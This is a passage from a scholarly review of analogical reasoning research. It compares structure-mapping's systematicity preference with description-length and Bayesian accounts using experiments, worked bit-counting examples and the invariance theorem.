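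The researchers tested this with 72 children, half of them aged 8 to 10 and half younger. (The paper gives the younger children's ages as 5 to 7 in its summary and 4 to 6 in its account of the method.) Each child acted out nine stories with toy animals, repeating each one with new animals before starting the next. Half the children heard versions with an explicit causal structure. In one of these, a chipmunk is very jealous and realises at the end that he shouldn't be, because it is better to have more friends. The other children heard the same events, but the chipmunk was good-looking instead of jealous and the story had no moral.

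The new animals could make the task easy or hard. One set of possible casts was as follows.

| Role | Original animal | Look-alike in the same role | Unrelated animal | Look-alike in a different role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | chipmunk | squirrel | elephant | zebra |
| Friend | robin | bluebird | shark | squirrel |
| Villain | horse | zebra | cricket | bluebird |

With the cast in the last column, a child who matches the animals by appearance will give the squirrel the chipmunk's part, although the squirrel is now the friend. Gentner and Toupin counted how many of each story's six main events the child acted out with the right animals.

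Children of both ages did almost perfectly when look-alikes kept their roles and worst when look-alikes changed roles. The causal versions significantly improved the older children's accuracy, but in planned comparisons this benefit appeared only in the hardest condition. Some of the older children corrected themselves by reasoning about the plot. One was about to use the wrong animal but then remembered that the greedy one had to get stuck in the well because it had eaten too much.

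Better memory for the causal stories probably doesn't explain the result. Every child had to act out the original story correctly before moving on, and when the look-alikes kept their roles, children remembered both kinds of story equally well. The causal structure helped when resemblance suggested the wrong mapping, as Gentner and Toupin had predicted. But the experimenter introduced the new animals in their roles, so there was a correct mapping and the children were not free to choose their own. The result shows that connected structure helps children stick to a mapping, but it doesn't show that they would have chosen that mapping for its structure.

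The evidence about age is weaker. The younger children showed no significant benefit from causal structure, but showing that they benefited less than the older children would require an interaction between age and causal structure, which the paper does not report. Gentner and Toupin also allow that the younger children may have been able to map a system of relations but unfamiliar with ideas such as jealousy and its consequences. Later research makes a general inability to map relations less likely. Gentner's 2025 review reports that even infants can form an abstraction by comparing examples. Young children often attend to conspicuous objects instead of relations. Some researchers attribute this to a lack of relational knowledge, and others to a limited ability to suppress a tempting response.

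### What people infer from a match

Markman (1997), in *Constraints on Analogical Inference*, studied cases in which one thing has several possible counterparts. Participants imagined a college dean who moves from one university to another. They read about causes and their consequences in departments at the old university. For instance, members of one department fought with each other and so avoided their offices. The descriptions of the new departments included only the causes, such as the fighting. Participants then predicted what might happen at the new university based on the dean's experience. In three of the four experiments, they also stated which old departments each new one was like.

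In the first experiment, with 32 people, each question gave them one fact about a new department. The old university supplied one consequence connected to this fact and five connected to other facts. If people had picked consequences at random, they would have mentioned unconnected ones five times as often. They averaged 0.52 connected consequences per question and 0.22 unconnected ones, so each connected consequence was about twelve times as likely to appear as each unconnected one. The 0.22 figure exaggerates how often people ignored the connections, because 17 of the 28 unconnected predictions came from a single question whose cause many people had misremembered. The other three experiments gave similar results, with averages of 1.26 to 1.45 connected consequences per question and 0.30 to 0.39 unconnected ones.

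Participants also made many predictions that had no basis in the old university. In the first experiment, these averaged 0.56 per question, slightly more than the connected consequences. Connection strongly affected what people took from the base, but people also relied on their general knowledge.

The second experiment is harder to reconcile with the idea that people choose one best mapping and then reason from it. Each new department shared two facts with one old department and one fact with each of two others. When 60 people named the departments that were alike, 47 matched the new Music department with English, which shared both facts, and only 25 and 17 matched it with the departments that shared one. But the strength of the overall match hardly affected their predictions. They averaged 0.64 consequences per question from the old department that shared both facts and 0.62 from the one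 that shared only the fact in question. If people had drawn inferences only from the mapping with the most structure, the first number should have been much larger. They seem to have followed the causal link attached to the fact in question. Markman cautions that people could look back at the old descriptions, and that the stronger match might have had more influence if they had relied on memory.

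He suggests that people build several one-to-one mappings and move between them. His third experiment, with 47 people, gives this some support. In it, one fact about a new department had two chains of consequences at the old university. People drew on both chains in 19 of 48 answers when the chains belonged to the same old department, and in 5 of 46 when they belonged to different ones. Using two departments requires two mappings, so the difference makes sense if switching between mappings takes effort. The fourth experiment, in which 78 people could no longer see the old descriptions, showed the same pattern. People drew on both chains in 36 answers when the chains came from the same department and in 8 when they came from different ones.

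If people did not keep their correspondences one-to-one, they might mix them within an inference. For example, someone could match the old English department with both Computer Science and Music, and conclude that grants for the computer scientists will lead the musicians to hire assistants. ACME can produce such mixtures, but Markman found none in the four experiments. This agrees with SME's strict rule, but the test was lenient because each question named a particular new department, and anyone who answered with a prediction about another department would have seemed to misunderstand the question. In her review, Gentner also cites a 2004 study by Krawczyk and colleagues to support the view that people aim for structurally consistent mappings.

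Markman's last experiment also bears on the eggplant objection. He added an isolated match by describing members of both the new Computer Science department and the old English department as active in social causes. Of the 78 people, 66 then said the two departments corresponded. But when they predicted the effects of the Computer Science department's research funding, they drew only 10 inferences from the English department, and only 3 of these concerned social causes. According to Markman, Lassaline (1996) had found something similar in arguments from one category to another. An extra shared property made the categories seem more alike, but people became more confident in the conclusion only if a relation linked what the categories shared to the property in question. In both studies, inferences depended on how the matches were connected rather than on how many there were.

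It is less clear whether people favour connections of every kind. Clement and Gentner, and Markman, used only causal connections in their stories. Their results therefore fit Gentner's rule, which favours connected systems of any kind, and Hesse's requirement that the connection be causal equally well. Markman recognises this limit and expects that people might draw fewer inferences from other relations. He also reports Lassaline's finding that causal relations are more salient in such arguments than relations of temporal order, which is evidence against the view that form alone determines what people carry over.

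Structure-mapping theory also predicts that a comparison will be more informative when the domain with more connected knowledge serves as the base for inferences. Bowdle and Gentner studied such asymmetries in 1997, and Markman counts their work among the evidence that people favour inferences from a shared system.

### Resemblance, prominence and memory

Gentner and Toupin's children did worse when resemblance suggested the wrong matches. Keane, Ledgeway and Duff (1991), in *Constraints on Analogical Mapping*, showed that resemblance helps adults when it suggests the correct ones. They used versions of the earlier puzzle about Steve, Bill, Tom and three dogs, which has only one solution. The 21 students had to match both the individuals and the words that described them.

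People took an average of 211 seconds to find the solution when none of the words in the two lists were alike, 165 seconds when the lists contained one similar pair ("intelligent" and "clever"), and 70 seconds when they contained three similar pairs, such as "tall" and "big". The earlier result about the order of the facts came from an experiment in the same study. In that experiment, 20 people took 178 seconds when the facts about Steve and Fido came first in both lists, and 363 seconds when Steve's came last.

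The experiments measured how long people took to find the correct mapping, not which mapping they preferred. People were told when an answer was wrong, and the similar words always matched up in the way the structure required. Still, the results suggest that people start with a mapping based on resemblance or position and revise it if it fails, rather than comparing all possible mappings and picking the one with the best structure. When several mappings are acceptable, people who work this way could stop at the first one they reach.

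The psychologist Andrew Ortony proposed that a metaphor conveys features that are prominent in the base but not in the target. On this account, "Billboards are like warts" means that billboards are ugly, because ugliness is more prominent in warts than in billboards. His account explains well why reversing the comparison changes its meaning. He and his colleagues also found larger differences in prominence for metaphors than for literal comparisons. But Gentner and Clement (1988), in *Evidence for Relational Selectivity in the Interpretation of Analogy and Metaphor*, point out that people in one of these studies rated how distinctive a feature was after reading the metaphor, and a comparison can itself make shared features stand out. According to Clement and Gentner, the 1988 research also found that the prominence of features before the comparison did not predict how people interpreted a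 metaphor. Prominence may still have some influence, and Markman suggests it as one reason why people sometimes carry over unconnected facts.

Surface resemblance has its largest effect before matching starts. In the experiments described so far, people had both domains in front of them or had just studied the base, but outside the laboratory they usually have to think of the base themselves. Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus reported in 1993 that people mostly recall cases that resemble the present one on the surface rather than cases with the same relational structure. Several other groups found the same. Critics objected that remembering stories supplied by an experimenter is an artificial task, and showed that people produce many more analogies when they want to persuade somebody. But those people might have invented their analogies instead of remembering them.

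Trench and Minervino (2015) addressed both objections by using popular films that participants had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. According to Gentner's review, they asked people to argue for a course of action in a situation analogous to one in a film. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70 per cent recalled the film and used it, compared with 30 per cent when only the relations matched. Even a person who follows systematicity perfectly when comparing two domains may therefore start from a base that merely looks similar. The gap narrows as people become experts in a field and get better at recalling cases by their relations.

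### More than one coherent mapping

The analogy between the Gulf crisis and the Second World War allows conflicting correspondences. Spellman and Holyoak used a survey and an experiment to study how people chose between them, then used science-fiction stories to test how general the results were. People strongly tended to produce mappings that met basic requirements of coherence, and ACME produced similar mappings when it simulated the two experiments. But people found more than one coherent mapping. The Roosevelt and Churchill mappings, for example, both keep each leader with his country. The study is therefore better evidence that people reject incoherent mappings than that they agree on the best coherent one.

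Markman's first experiment contained a more exact tie. For 16 participants, the new Music department shared one fact with Biology and one with English. Of these, 9 matched it with Biology and 7 with English, and only 2 named both. Although the instructions had encouraged people to name several departments, most chose only one, and they were split over which.

In 1996, Spellman and Holyoak studied ties like this one. Markman describes a version in which one country corresponded to a second by its military power and to a third by its economic strength. People who had to state the correspondences named more than one. Spellman and Holyoak considered that people might accept a mapping in which one item has two counterparts, or might form several one-to-one mappings and report from all of them. In another version, people continued the plot of a soap opera by analogy with a second one, and their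 continuations almost always kept the relationships between corresponding characters. When Spellman and Holyoak changed people's goals, the mappings changed too.

This last result confirms that purpose can determine which mapping people choose. It does not show whether purpose acts while the mapping forms, as in ACME, or only before and after, as supporters of structure-mapping theory maintain, because people's answers would change in either case.

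People can choose what to map without having a goal. Clement and Gentner gave people no problem to solve in the target domain and made both facts equally relevant to the characters' aims. People still preferred the fact with the shared cause. This counts against Holyoak's early view, which he later modified, that only a goal can determine what to map. But when structure doesn't favor one match over another, people can choose by usefulness. Markman cites experiments from 1996 in which Keane kept the structure of the two problems constant and varied only how easily people could adapt the old solution to the new problem. People were more likely to carry over the solution that was easier to adapt.

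People do prefer connected systems, but the evidence for this is narrower than its reputation suggests. Gentner's 2025 review lists the preference among the hallmark findings about analogy, but the two studies it cites for it are from 1991 and 1993, both by her own research group. Clement and Gentner, Gentner and Toupin, and Markman all tested people in the United States, mostly at universities, using stories they had written for the experiments. These studies show that people favour facts tied to a shared causal system when both domains are in front of them or fresh in memory. None of the studies ran the most direct test of Gentner's rule, which would have people choose between a set of object correspondences that preserves a connected system and a conflicting set that preserves the same number of isolated relations. When two sets of correspondences were equally coherent, people who had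 a goal chose the set that suited it. Among people without a goal, some chose one set, some chose the other and some reported both.

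## Where systematicity and description length disagree

SME's structural evaluation score and description length can rank a connected system and the same number of isolated relations in opposite orders. None of the experiments on systematicity offered this choice, though it is easy to construct on paper.

### Twenty bits against twenty-four

In this small example with invented relations, the base has the objects a, b and c, and the target has x, y and z.

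| Base | Target |
|---|---|
| CAUSE[R₁(a, b), R₂(b, c)] | CAUSE[R₁(x, y), R₂(y, z)] |
| R₃(a, b) | R₃(y, z) |
| R₄(b, c) | R₄(z, x) |
| R₅(a, c) | R₅(y, x) |

The mapping a → x, b → y, c → z preserves only the causal chain in the first row. The mapping a → y, b → z, c → x preserves the three isolated facts but not the chain. Each mapping preserves three relations and matches three objects, so counting matches gives a tie. Trickle-down scoring, with the weights used earlier for the same two structures, gives the chain 2.9 and the isolated facts 1.5.

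Suppose naming a predicate takes 4 bits and naming an object takes 2, and that brackets and commas are free. Someone who already has the base can omit from the target's description whatever the mapping carries over. The chain contains three predicates and names objects four times, so it saves 3 × 4 + 4 × 2 = 20 bits. The isolated facts contain three predicates but name objects six times, so they save 3 × 4 + 6 × 2 = 24 bits. The writer must also specify the mapping and say which of the base's four statements carry over, but this takes the same number of bits either way. In this code, carrying over the isolated facts therefore gives a description 4 bits shorter than carrying over the chain.

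The difference comes from CAUSE, which takes statements as its arguments. It names no objects itself, so matching it shortens the description less than matching a relation between objects. *SMTB* (2026), a paper on a fast method of structure mapping, lists the preference for larger systems separately from the extra preference for nested relations. Description length also rewards a larger overlap, because less is left to write out, but it gives no bonus for nesting.

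### One more episode

The preferred mapping changes if the causal statement is a general law. Suppose that in the base, whenever R₁ holds between a and b, R₂ follows between b and c. Under the chain mapping, the corresponding law in the target is that whenever R₁(x, y) happens, R₂(y, z) follows. Each further record of R₁(x, y) can then omit R₂(y, z), which saves another 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 bits. After one further episode, the chain mapping has saved 28 bits in total and the rival mapping 24. The rival mapping translates the law as "whenever R₁(y, z) happens, R₂(z, x) follows", which does not predict R₂(y, z) in these episodes.

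This calculation adds three assumptions to the original example: that the causal statement is a law and not a report of one event, that the law holds in the target as well as the base, and that more episodes will come. The size of the saving also depends on how much the law predicts. If the law doesn't specify which object takes the place of z, naming that object takes 2 bits and the chain leads by only 26 to 24.

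Someone who uses the rival mapping has to write out the target's causal statement in full, and could mark it as a law by adding one more predicate name, which takes 4 bits. They would then also save 8 bits per episode, and the two mappings would give descriptions of equal length from the first episode on. The chain mapping keeps its advantage only if the base is the reason for believing that the target obeys the law.

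The target description in an analogy usually lacks the causal statement. The description of heat flow, for instance, has no CAUSE statement. If we delete CAUSE from the target here as well, the chain mapping initially saves only 16 bits. It equals the other mapping after one episode, and after two it saves 32 bits to the other's 24. The causal law is now a candidate inference, which we can draw before we have enough data to discover the law in the target, but it may be false.

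### A bet and a bill

One can therefore read systematicity as a preference for mappings that may help compress what we learn later, and description length as a measure of how many bits it takes to describe what we already know. Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1997) come close to the first half of this reading in *Towards a Computational Model of Evaluating and Using Analogical Inferences*, where they describe systematicity as a tacit preference for inferential power. They also gave SME two scores for each candidate inference. The support score adds up the scores of the matches on which the inference rests. The extrapolation score is roughly the share of the inference that is new. It is 0 if the target already contains everything in the inference and 1 if nothing in the mapping supports it.

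The researchers consider more support always better, but the right amount of extrapolation depends on the task. Extrapolation measures how much we risk by accepting an inference. High extrapolation suits brainstorming, and low extrapolation may suit comparisons between familiar situations of the same kind.

One example shows how a law that holds in one domain can fail in another. Some people believe that a cold house warms up faster if they set the thermostat higher than the temperature they want, often because they compare the thermostat to a car's gas pedal. SME compared the two and wrongly inferred from the car that the thermostat's setting controls how much heat the furnace supplies. This inference had a support score of 6.0 and an extrapolation score of 0.27. A second program, which reasoned about the physics of heating, rejected the inference because nothing in its theory could change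 the furnace's heat output.

### Where the reading breaks down

An extra level of nesting can raise SME's score proportionally more than it raises the saving in description length. Suppose both domains wrap the causal chain in one more statement, RUMOURED{CAUSE[…]}. Under the scoring rule that gave the chain 2.9, the extra level raises the total to 4.8, because more support trickles down to everything below it. The saving in description length rises only from 20 to 24 bits, since the shared rumour takes 4 bits to write down, and the rumour adds nothing to the saving on later episodes. Systematicity treats depth as a sign of a law, which works if the people who write the descriptions nest their laws and leave incidental facts unnested.

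Exceptions cause a different problem. Suppose the law sometimes predicts R₂ when R₂ does not happen, and that cancelling a false prediction takes 4 bits. If the prediction comes true in half of the episodes, the average saving is 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 4 = 2 bits per episode, and the chain needs three episodes to take the lead, by 26 to 24. If it comes true in only a third of them, the average saving is zero and the chain never catches up. SME gives the causal statement the same score in all these cases, because the statement appears once in each description however often it fails. Description length increases with every exception, so when there is a long record of failures, it is a better guide to future episodes than systematicity.

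Attributes can also be more useful than structure-mapping theory assumes. METAL(x) takes only 6 bits to state, and someone who has learned that metals conduct electricity can then leave out CONDUCTS(x), which also takes 6 bits, for every further metal object. Gentner's rules discard such attributes even when they are the best predictors available.

Forbus and colleagues ran into this problem when they simulated Lassaline's experiments. SME's support score reproduced her finding that a conclusion seems stronger when a causal relation links it to a shared property. But they acknowledge that extra shared attributes also strengthened the conclusion in Lassaline's data, and that their model does not reproduce this effect. Markman, however, reports no such effect in his account of her study.

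### Bayesian accounts

A Bayesian can use the same probabilities for known and future facts. If code lengths correspond to probabilities, the 4-bit advantage of the isolated facts means odds of 16 to 1 in their favour, and one further episode changes the odds to 16 to 1 in favour of the chain. Before that episode, a Bayesian would choose the chain only with a strong enough prior reason, such as experience that connected systems tend to recur.

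Battleday and Griffiths (2020) directly relate systematicity to probability in *Analogy as Nonparametric Bayesian Inference over Relational Systems*. In their model, a learner remembers the structure of each earlier environment and makes predictions about a new one by averaging over these structures, each weighted by its posterior probability. This probability combines the structure's prior weight with how well it explains what the learner has seen so far. They argue that this agrees with systematicity because a match between two systems has a higher posterior probability when the structures that generate the data are deeper. They cite *A Generative Theory of Similarity* (Kemp, Bernstein and Tenenbaum, 2005) for this claim.

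However, a deeper structure has a higher posterior probability when it makes the data more probable, and nesting that predicts nothing does not do this. Systematicity and Bayesian inference therefore agree when depth comes with predictive power, but disagree about the rumour.

Battleday and Griffiths ran an experiment, which did not vary depth, in which 600 people moved coloured blocks on a screen to find out which ones lit up on contact. The blocks came in two colours, and colour alone decided whether one block would light up another, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible games. Everyone played two training games and then a test game, which began with two blocks of one colour and one block of the other. Before seeing any two blocks of the second colour touch, people had to predict how a new block of that colour would interact with the one already there. For a third of the people, neither training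 game had the same structure as the test game. For another third one did, and for the rest both did. Scores rose with the number of matching games.

The model explains this by counting the training games that had each structure. When the question is asked, two structures fit what people have seen, and only one implies that the blocks will interact. Each structure starts with a weight of 0.5 and gains 1 for every training game that had it. If we ignore structures that contradict the evidence, the probability of an interaction is 0.5 with no matching game, 1.5/2 = 0.75 with one and 2.5/3 ≈ 0.83 with two. People's answers fitted the model's predictions well with no matching game and with two, but after one, people were less confident than the model predicted.

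This learner favours structures that have recurred, whatever their depth, so its guesses improve with experience in a way that guesses based on form alone do not. The experiment also shows how useful an attribute with a short description can be, because a new block's colour determined how it would interact with every other block. But the colours changed from game to game, so people had to carry over the relation "same colour as" rather than the colours themselves.

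Safron (2019), in *Bayesian Analogical Cybernetics*, also attributes the preference for systematicity to Bayesian model selection, which favors hypotheses that explain the most observations with the least complexity. He does not support this with a model or data.

Averaging also avoids a weakness that SME's score and description length share when people use them to pick a single winner. Vitányi and Li (2008), in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, give the example of a coin that lands heads with probability either 1/3 or 2/3, where the evidence makes the first value twice as likely as the second. The best single hypothesis predicts heads with probability 1/3. The best prediction weighs both hypotheses and gives

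2/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9.

Vitányi and Li nevertheless conclude from their mathematical analysis that compressing the data is almost always the best strategy for prediction too. So for a learner with plenty of data, there may be little difference between choosing the hypothesis that compresses best and choosing the one that predicts best. The difference matters in analogy, where there is often very little data about the target.

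### Patterns that cover both domains

Another line of research gets some of the effects of systematicity by measuring complexity alone. It uses anti-unification, which finds the most specific pattern that covers two expressions, with variables where they differ. The pattern for f(a, c) and f(b, c) is f(X, c). Heuristic-driven theory projection (HDTP) builds an analogy by anti-unifying statements from the base and the target, pair by pair. In *Heuristic-Driven Theory Projection*, Schmidt, Krumnack and colleagues (2014) describe anti-unification combined with a measure of complexity as the core of the method.

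In *Restricted Higher-Order Anti-Unification for Analogy Making*, Krumnack, Schwering and colleagues work through a version of the water and heat example in which the coffee warms a beryllium cube. They assign a number to every step needed to get from the pattern back to the original statements. For example, replacing a variable with a name counts as 1, and inserting a new variable counts as 1 plus the number of arguments it takes.

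HDTP first matches "a pipe connects the beaker and the vial" with "a bar connects the coffee in the cup and the cube", using the pattern "C connects A and B". The pattern has a complexity of 3 on the water side and 7 on the heat side, because "the coffee in the cup" takes several steps to build.

The program then compares the height of the water in the two vessels with the temperatures of the coffee and the cube. A general pattern for this pair is "T is greater for A than for B". A more specific one also keeps the fact that both statements mention something inside a container. Taken alone, the specific pattern has the shorter description length, 8 + 4 = 12, compared with 9 + 7 = 16 for the general one under the same scoring. But the general pattern can reuse the values of A and B from the first pair, so it adds only 7 + 1 = 8. HDTP therefore prefers the general pattern.

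Reuse reverses the result here, as it did when the law applied to a further episode. Reuse also makes a shared function worth defining in the programs that Elmoznino and colleagues discuss. In HDTP, statements about the same objects become less complex to match together, so a coherent set of correspondences has an advantage without a separate rule favouring it. Gust and Kühnberger, in *Explaining Effective Learning by Analogical Reasoning*, suggest that this kind of analogy-making explains how people learn from much less data than machine-learning algorithms usually require.

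But HDTP's costs do not reward depth. In the example with x, y and z, the chain and the isolated facts tie at a total cost of 6, because both need three variables, each filled once on each side. Krumnack and colleagues also measure the size of a pattern by counting its symbols and their argument places. By that measure, the chain has size 9, and the three isolated facts have a combined size of 9. The isolated facts came out 4 bits ahead under the earlier code only because it counted object names and not the argument places of CAUSE.

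Anti-unification does not require counting. *Analogical Proportions II* (Antić, 2024) studies puzzles of the form "a is to b as c is to what?" and collects the rules that justify each possible answer. An answer fails if another one has all the same justifications and at least one more. If each of two answers has a justification the other lacks, both can stand, however many each has. A criterion of this kind would leave open the choice between the chain and the isolated facts.

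### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have tested systematicity against description length on mappings where the two disagree. The nearest results, from Kemp, Goodman and Tenenbaum's *Learning and using relational theories*, concern learning. The paper proposes that people store theories about relations in a logical language and find theories more complex when they take longer to state in it. In two experiments, this proposal explained people's learning and reasoning better than a rival approach did. The result supports description length as a measure of what people find simple, even for relational knowledge, but it does not show which of two rival mappings they would choose.

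Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues (2025) offer some support for adding a further preference to description length. Their system learns logical rules from noisy data, and it favours more general programs as well as weighing a program's complexity against its accuracy. In several domains, including game playing and drug design, it significantly outperformed earlier methods, including ones that search for the program with the minimum description length. But generality is different from nesting, and the task was to learn rules from examples rather than to choose between analogies.

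A direct test could turn the chain and the isolated facts into two short stories and ask people which characters correspond. Half would expect to predict further episodes in the target, and half would only have to summarise what they had read. If people prefer connected systems because they help predict new data, the first group should choose the chain more often. If they prefer connected systems whether or not they need to make predictions, both groups should choose it equally often. Clement and Gentner's first experiment is weak evidence for the second outcome, because people there had nothing to predict and still preferred the fact with the shared cause. However, their choice did not affect which objects corresponded, and the shared cause gave that fact an additional match, so a preference for shorter descriptions could also explain the result.

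## How far the choice depends on the way the domains are written down

The causal chain's score of 2.9 and its saving of 20 bits both depend on the notation used for the two domains. An equivalent notation could change either number, and perhaps also which mapping ranks first. This is acceptable in psychology, since people do think about the same thing in different ways. But a criterion for deciding which mapping is correct should give the same result in any equivalent notation.

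### One fact in several notations

Falkenhainer and colleagues raise the problem themselves. The statements

RED(block)

COLOUR(block) = RED

are logically equivalent, but SME treats them differently. RED(block) is an attribute, so SME's rules for analogy ignore it unless it belongs to a larger structure. The other statement is a relation, namely equality, between a function and a constant. Because SME lets one function stand in for another, this version can match SIZE(ball) = LARGE, with colour corresponding to size and red to large. The authors assume that at any moment a person holds a given piece of information in only one of the two forms. This makes the program's behaviour definite, but it leaves open which form the person has.

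Gentner's first two rules are to discard attributes and to try to keep relations, but the same fact can be written as either. If we fill in the second argument of REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun), we get the attribute SUN-ORBITING(planet), which we would discard. If we write YELLOW(sun) as HAS-COLOUR(sun, yellow), it becomes a relation, which we would try to keep.

Notation also affects depth. One can write "the coffee is warmer than the ice" as HOTTER(coffee, ice cube) or as GREATER[TEMPERATURE(coffee), TEMPERATURE(ice cube)]. Suppose the base and the target both contain such a comparison, and apply the scoring rule that gave the causal chain 2.9, treating functions like relations. Each match passes twice its score to its arguments. The short version scores 0.1 for HOTTER and 0.2 for each object, for a total of 0.5. The long version scores 0.1 for GREATER, 0.3 for each function and 0.6 for each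 object, for a total of 1.9.

The higher score is defensible because the long version names temperature as a quantity, which the analogy with pressure needs. But a wrapper that adds nothing also raises the score, and that defence doesn't cover it. Suppose an isolated relation is written in both domains as TRUE{TRUE[R(a, b)]}. The two wrappers score 0.1 and 0.3, R scores 0.7 and each object reaches the limit of 1. The total is 3.1, more than the whole causal chain scores. Nobody would describe a domain this way on purpose, but the scoring rule allows it. According to Gentner and Forbus, the current version of SME also favours the deeper of two kernels that have the same number of statements.

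Descriptions can also differ in their level of detail. Falkenhainer and colleagues note that someone could classify the story of Icarus simply as a Greek myth, describe its main events (the wax melts, which causes Icarus to fall), or break it down into tiny actions. If the base and target are described at different levels, they may share no predicates, and SME then finds no analogy. If both descriptions are very detailed, SME finds too many meaningless matches. Falkenhainer and colleagues suggest running SME repeatedly, using the definitions of the predicates to make each description more or less abstract until the match has a useful size. Whoever decides what size is useful would then influence the mapping.

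They were also exploring a looser rule for matching predicates, under which a match between different relations scores exponentially lower the further apart the relations are in a hierarchy of concepts. This makes SME less sensitive to the choice of words, but the score depends on how many intermediate concepts somebody put into the hierarchy.

*SMTB* argues that whether a statement is higher-order is often an arbitrary side effect of notation. In predicate logic, a statement has a higher order than the statements it contains, but not than those it follows from. FATHER(Fred, Pops) follows from PARENT(Fred, Pops) and MAN(Pops), yet all three have the same order. Relations can also form a circle, which makes it unclear which has the highest order.

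The paper's matching program, also named SMTB, therefore gives no bonus for depth and scores a mapping only by the number and weight of the matches that fit together. It tends to find deep systems anyway, because they usually overlap more. On 5,845 pairs of descriptions from SME's own collection, the paper reports that SMTB ran 5 to 15 times as fast as SME and was about 50 per cent better at finding mappings in large nested domains. This is good evidence that a matcher doesn't need a bonus for depth. But SMTB's score depends on notation. If every matched statement has the same weight, replacing FATHER with PARENT and MAN in both descriptions gives two points instead of one.

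The paper also shows how notation can prevent SME from finding a match. A student who turns 4x + 1 = 3² into 4x + 1 = 9 has changed only the right-hand side. SME matches the two left-hand sides but cannot match the two EQUAL statements, because 3² contains a 3 and a 2 that have no counterparts in 9. Entering 3² as a single number would remove this obstacle. SMTB allows elements without counterparts and can match the whole equations.

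### Surface detail and 343 settings

Forbus and Gentner (1989), in *Structural Evaluation of Analogies*, tested how SME's results change with the amount of surface detail in the descriptions. They write that small differences between logically equivalent representations can greatly affect a program's performance, so testing it on many topics is not always enough.

Forbus and Gentner used judgements from an earlier experiment, in which people read a large set of stories and later rated how sound an inference from one story to another would be. People rated pairs with the same relational structure as sounder than pairs that merely looked alike. The simulation used three triads, each with a base story, an analogous story and a look-alike. A version of SME passed if it scored the analogous story above the look-alike in all three.

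The researchers encoded the triads in three ways. The first encoding consisted mostly of abstract information. In the second, a neutral one, the look-alike and the analogous story had the same number of local matches with the base. In the third, the look-alike had twice as many as the analogous story. The researchers suspected that the third encoding is closest to human memory, because people can see far more than they can explain. They called this idea the Specificity Conjecture but acknowledged that there was very little direct evidence about the form of mental representations.

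SME now had three adjustable weights: the starting score of a matched relation or attribute, the starting score of a matched function, and the factor by which a match multiplies its score before passing it down. Forbus and Gentner tried seven values of each, for a total of 7³ = 343 settings. They also compared two ways of combining the amounts that a match receives. In the original program, each further amount adds less as the score approaches 1. The alternative adds the amounts and caps the total at 1. A third method passes nothing down but gives each match a bonus for its order. The table gives the share of settings that passed.

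| Method | Mostly abstract | Neutral | Mostly surface detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing scores down, original combination | 4.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Passing scores down, addition with a limit | 75.8% | 41.1% | 18.1% |
| Bonus for order | 69.1% | 47.2% | 0% |

The people and the stories were the same throughout, so the differences along each row come from the encoding. With the original way of combining scores, only 14 of the 343 settings passed even on the most favourable encoding. Falkenhainer and colleagues had found in preliminary trials that the rankings were not very sensitive to the weights, but this study shows that they can be.

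The top two rows are not perfectly comparable. The original method requires a factor below 1, whereas the researchers tried factors of up to 16 with simple addition. No factor of 1 or less worked for all three encodings with simple addition either. Some of the original method's failures may therefore come from the limit on the factor rather than from how it combines scores.

The result also partly favours structure-mapping theory, because some settings passed on all three encodings. These included every setting tested with low starting scores (0.001 to 0.01 for relations and attributes, 0.0001 to 0.01 for functions) and a factor between 4 and 16. One set of weights was therefore enough for the range of encodings tested. The bonus for order, which rewards a match for being high up in the structure, could not cope with a lot of surface detail, whereas passing scores down, which rewards a match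 for its connections, could. This is some support for treating connectedness, rather than depth, as the important part of systematicity.

However, enough surface detail will defeat any of these settings. Suppose relations and attributes start at 0.01 and the factor is 4, which is within the successful range. The causal chain CAUSE[R₁(a, b), R₂(b, c)] then scores

0.01 + 2 × 0.05 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.91.

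A matched attribute scores 0.01 and passes four times that, 0.04, to its object. Nineteen matched attributes spread over three objects therefore add up to 0.95, which is more than the chain scores. If the factor is 1 instead of 4, the chain scores 0.13 and seven attributes are enough to outscore it. A higher factor raises the number of attributes needed, but enough of them will always outscore the chain. This also matters for the current version of SME, which looks for matches at every level, including attributes (Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues, 2017).

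The study's target was modest, since a setting had to get only three comparisons in the right order. The study also varied the amount of surface information in the descriptions, not the way a given fact was expressed, so it does not show how replacing HOTTER with GREATER would affect people's judgements or SME's.

### What the invariance theorem guarantees

For description length, the limit on how much a change of general-purpose language can matter comes from the invariance theorem. If K_A(x) and K_B(x) are the complexities of a string x in two such languages, A and B, there is a constant c such that, for every x,

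|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c.

The proof uses an interpreter for A, written in B, that reads any program in A and runs it. Putting this interpreter in front of the shortest program in A that prints x gives a program in B that prints x, so K_B(x) is at most K_A(x) plus the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction with an interpreter for B written in A, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

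A similar argument applies to changes in how the domains themselves are written. A short program can replace every statement such as RED(block) with COLOUR(block) = RED, and another can change them back. Rewriting a description this way therefore changes its complexity by no more than about the length of the longer program, however many coloured blocks it describes.

The guarantee is weaker for a choice between two answers, because a change of language can lengthen one and shorten the other. If one answer is 4 bits shorter than the other in A, it could be up to 2c − 4 bits longer in B. It is certain to remain shorter only if the difference in A is more than 2c. With interpreters of 1,000 bits, the difference would have to exceed 2,000 bits, whereas the differences in the examples so far were between 1 and 32.

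One can even build a language to reverse a particular choice. In the puzzle ABC : ABD :: IJK : x, suppose that language A gives the answer IJL a shorter program than IJD. In a new language B, the program "0" prints the four strings with IJD as the answer, and "1" followed by any program in A does whatever that program does. B is still a general-purpose language, because it can do everything A can with programs one bit longer. But the program for IJD is now a single bit, shorter than any program for IJL. B is obviously rigged, but the theorem still applies to it, so the theorem alone can't justify preferring IJL.

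Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, draws a similar conclusion for statistics. When there are few data, the theorem is of little use, and the hypothesis with the shortest program may depend on arbitrary details of a language's syntax. The simpler codes used in practice have a similar problem. If a hypothesis H assigns probabilities to the data D, the data have a natural length given H, −log₂ P(D | H), but H itself has no equally natural length and may be short in one code and very long in another.

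A small change in the length of predicate names can reverse the choice between the chain and the three isolated facts. When every predicate had a 4-bit name, the isolated facts saved 24 bits and the chain saved 20. If R₃, R₄ and R₅ are common predicates and therefore get 2-bit names, the isolated facts save only 3 × 2 + 6 × 2 = 18 bits, which is less than the chain's 20.

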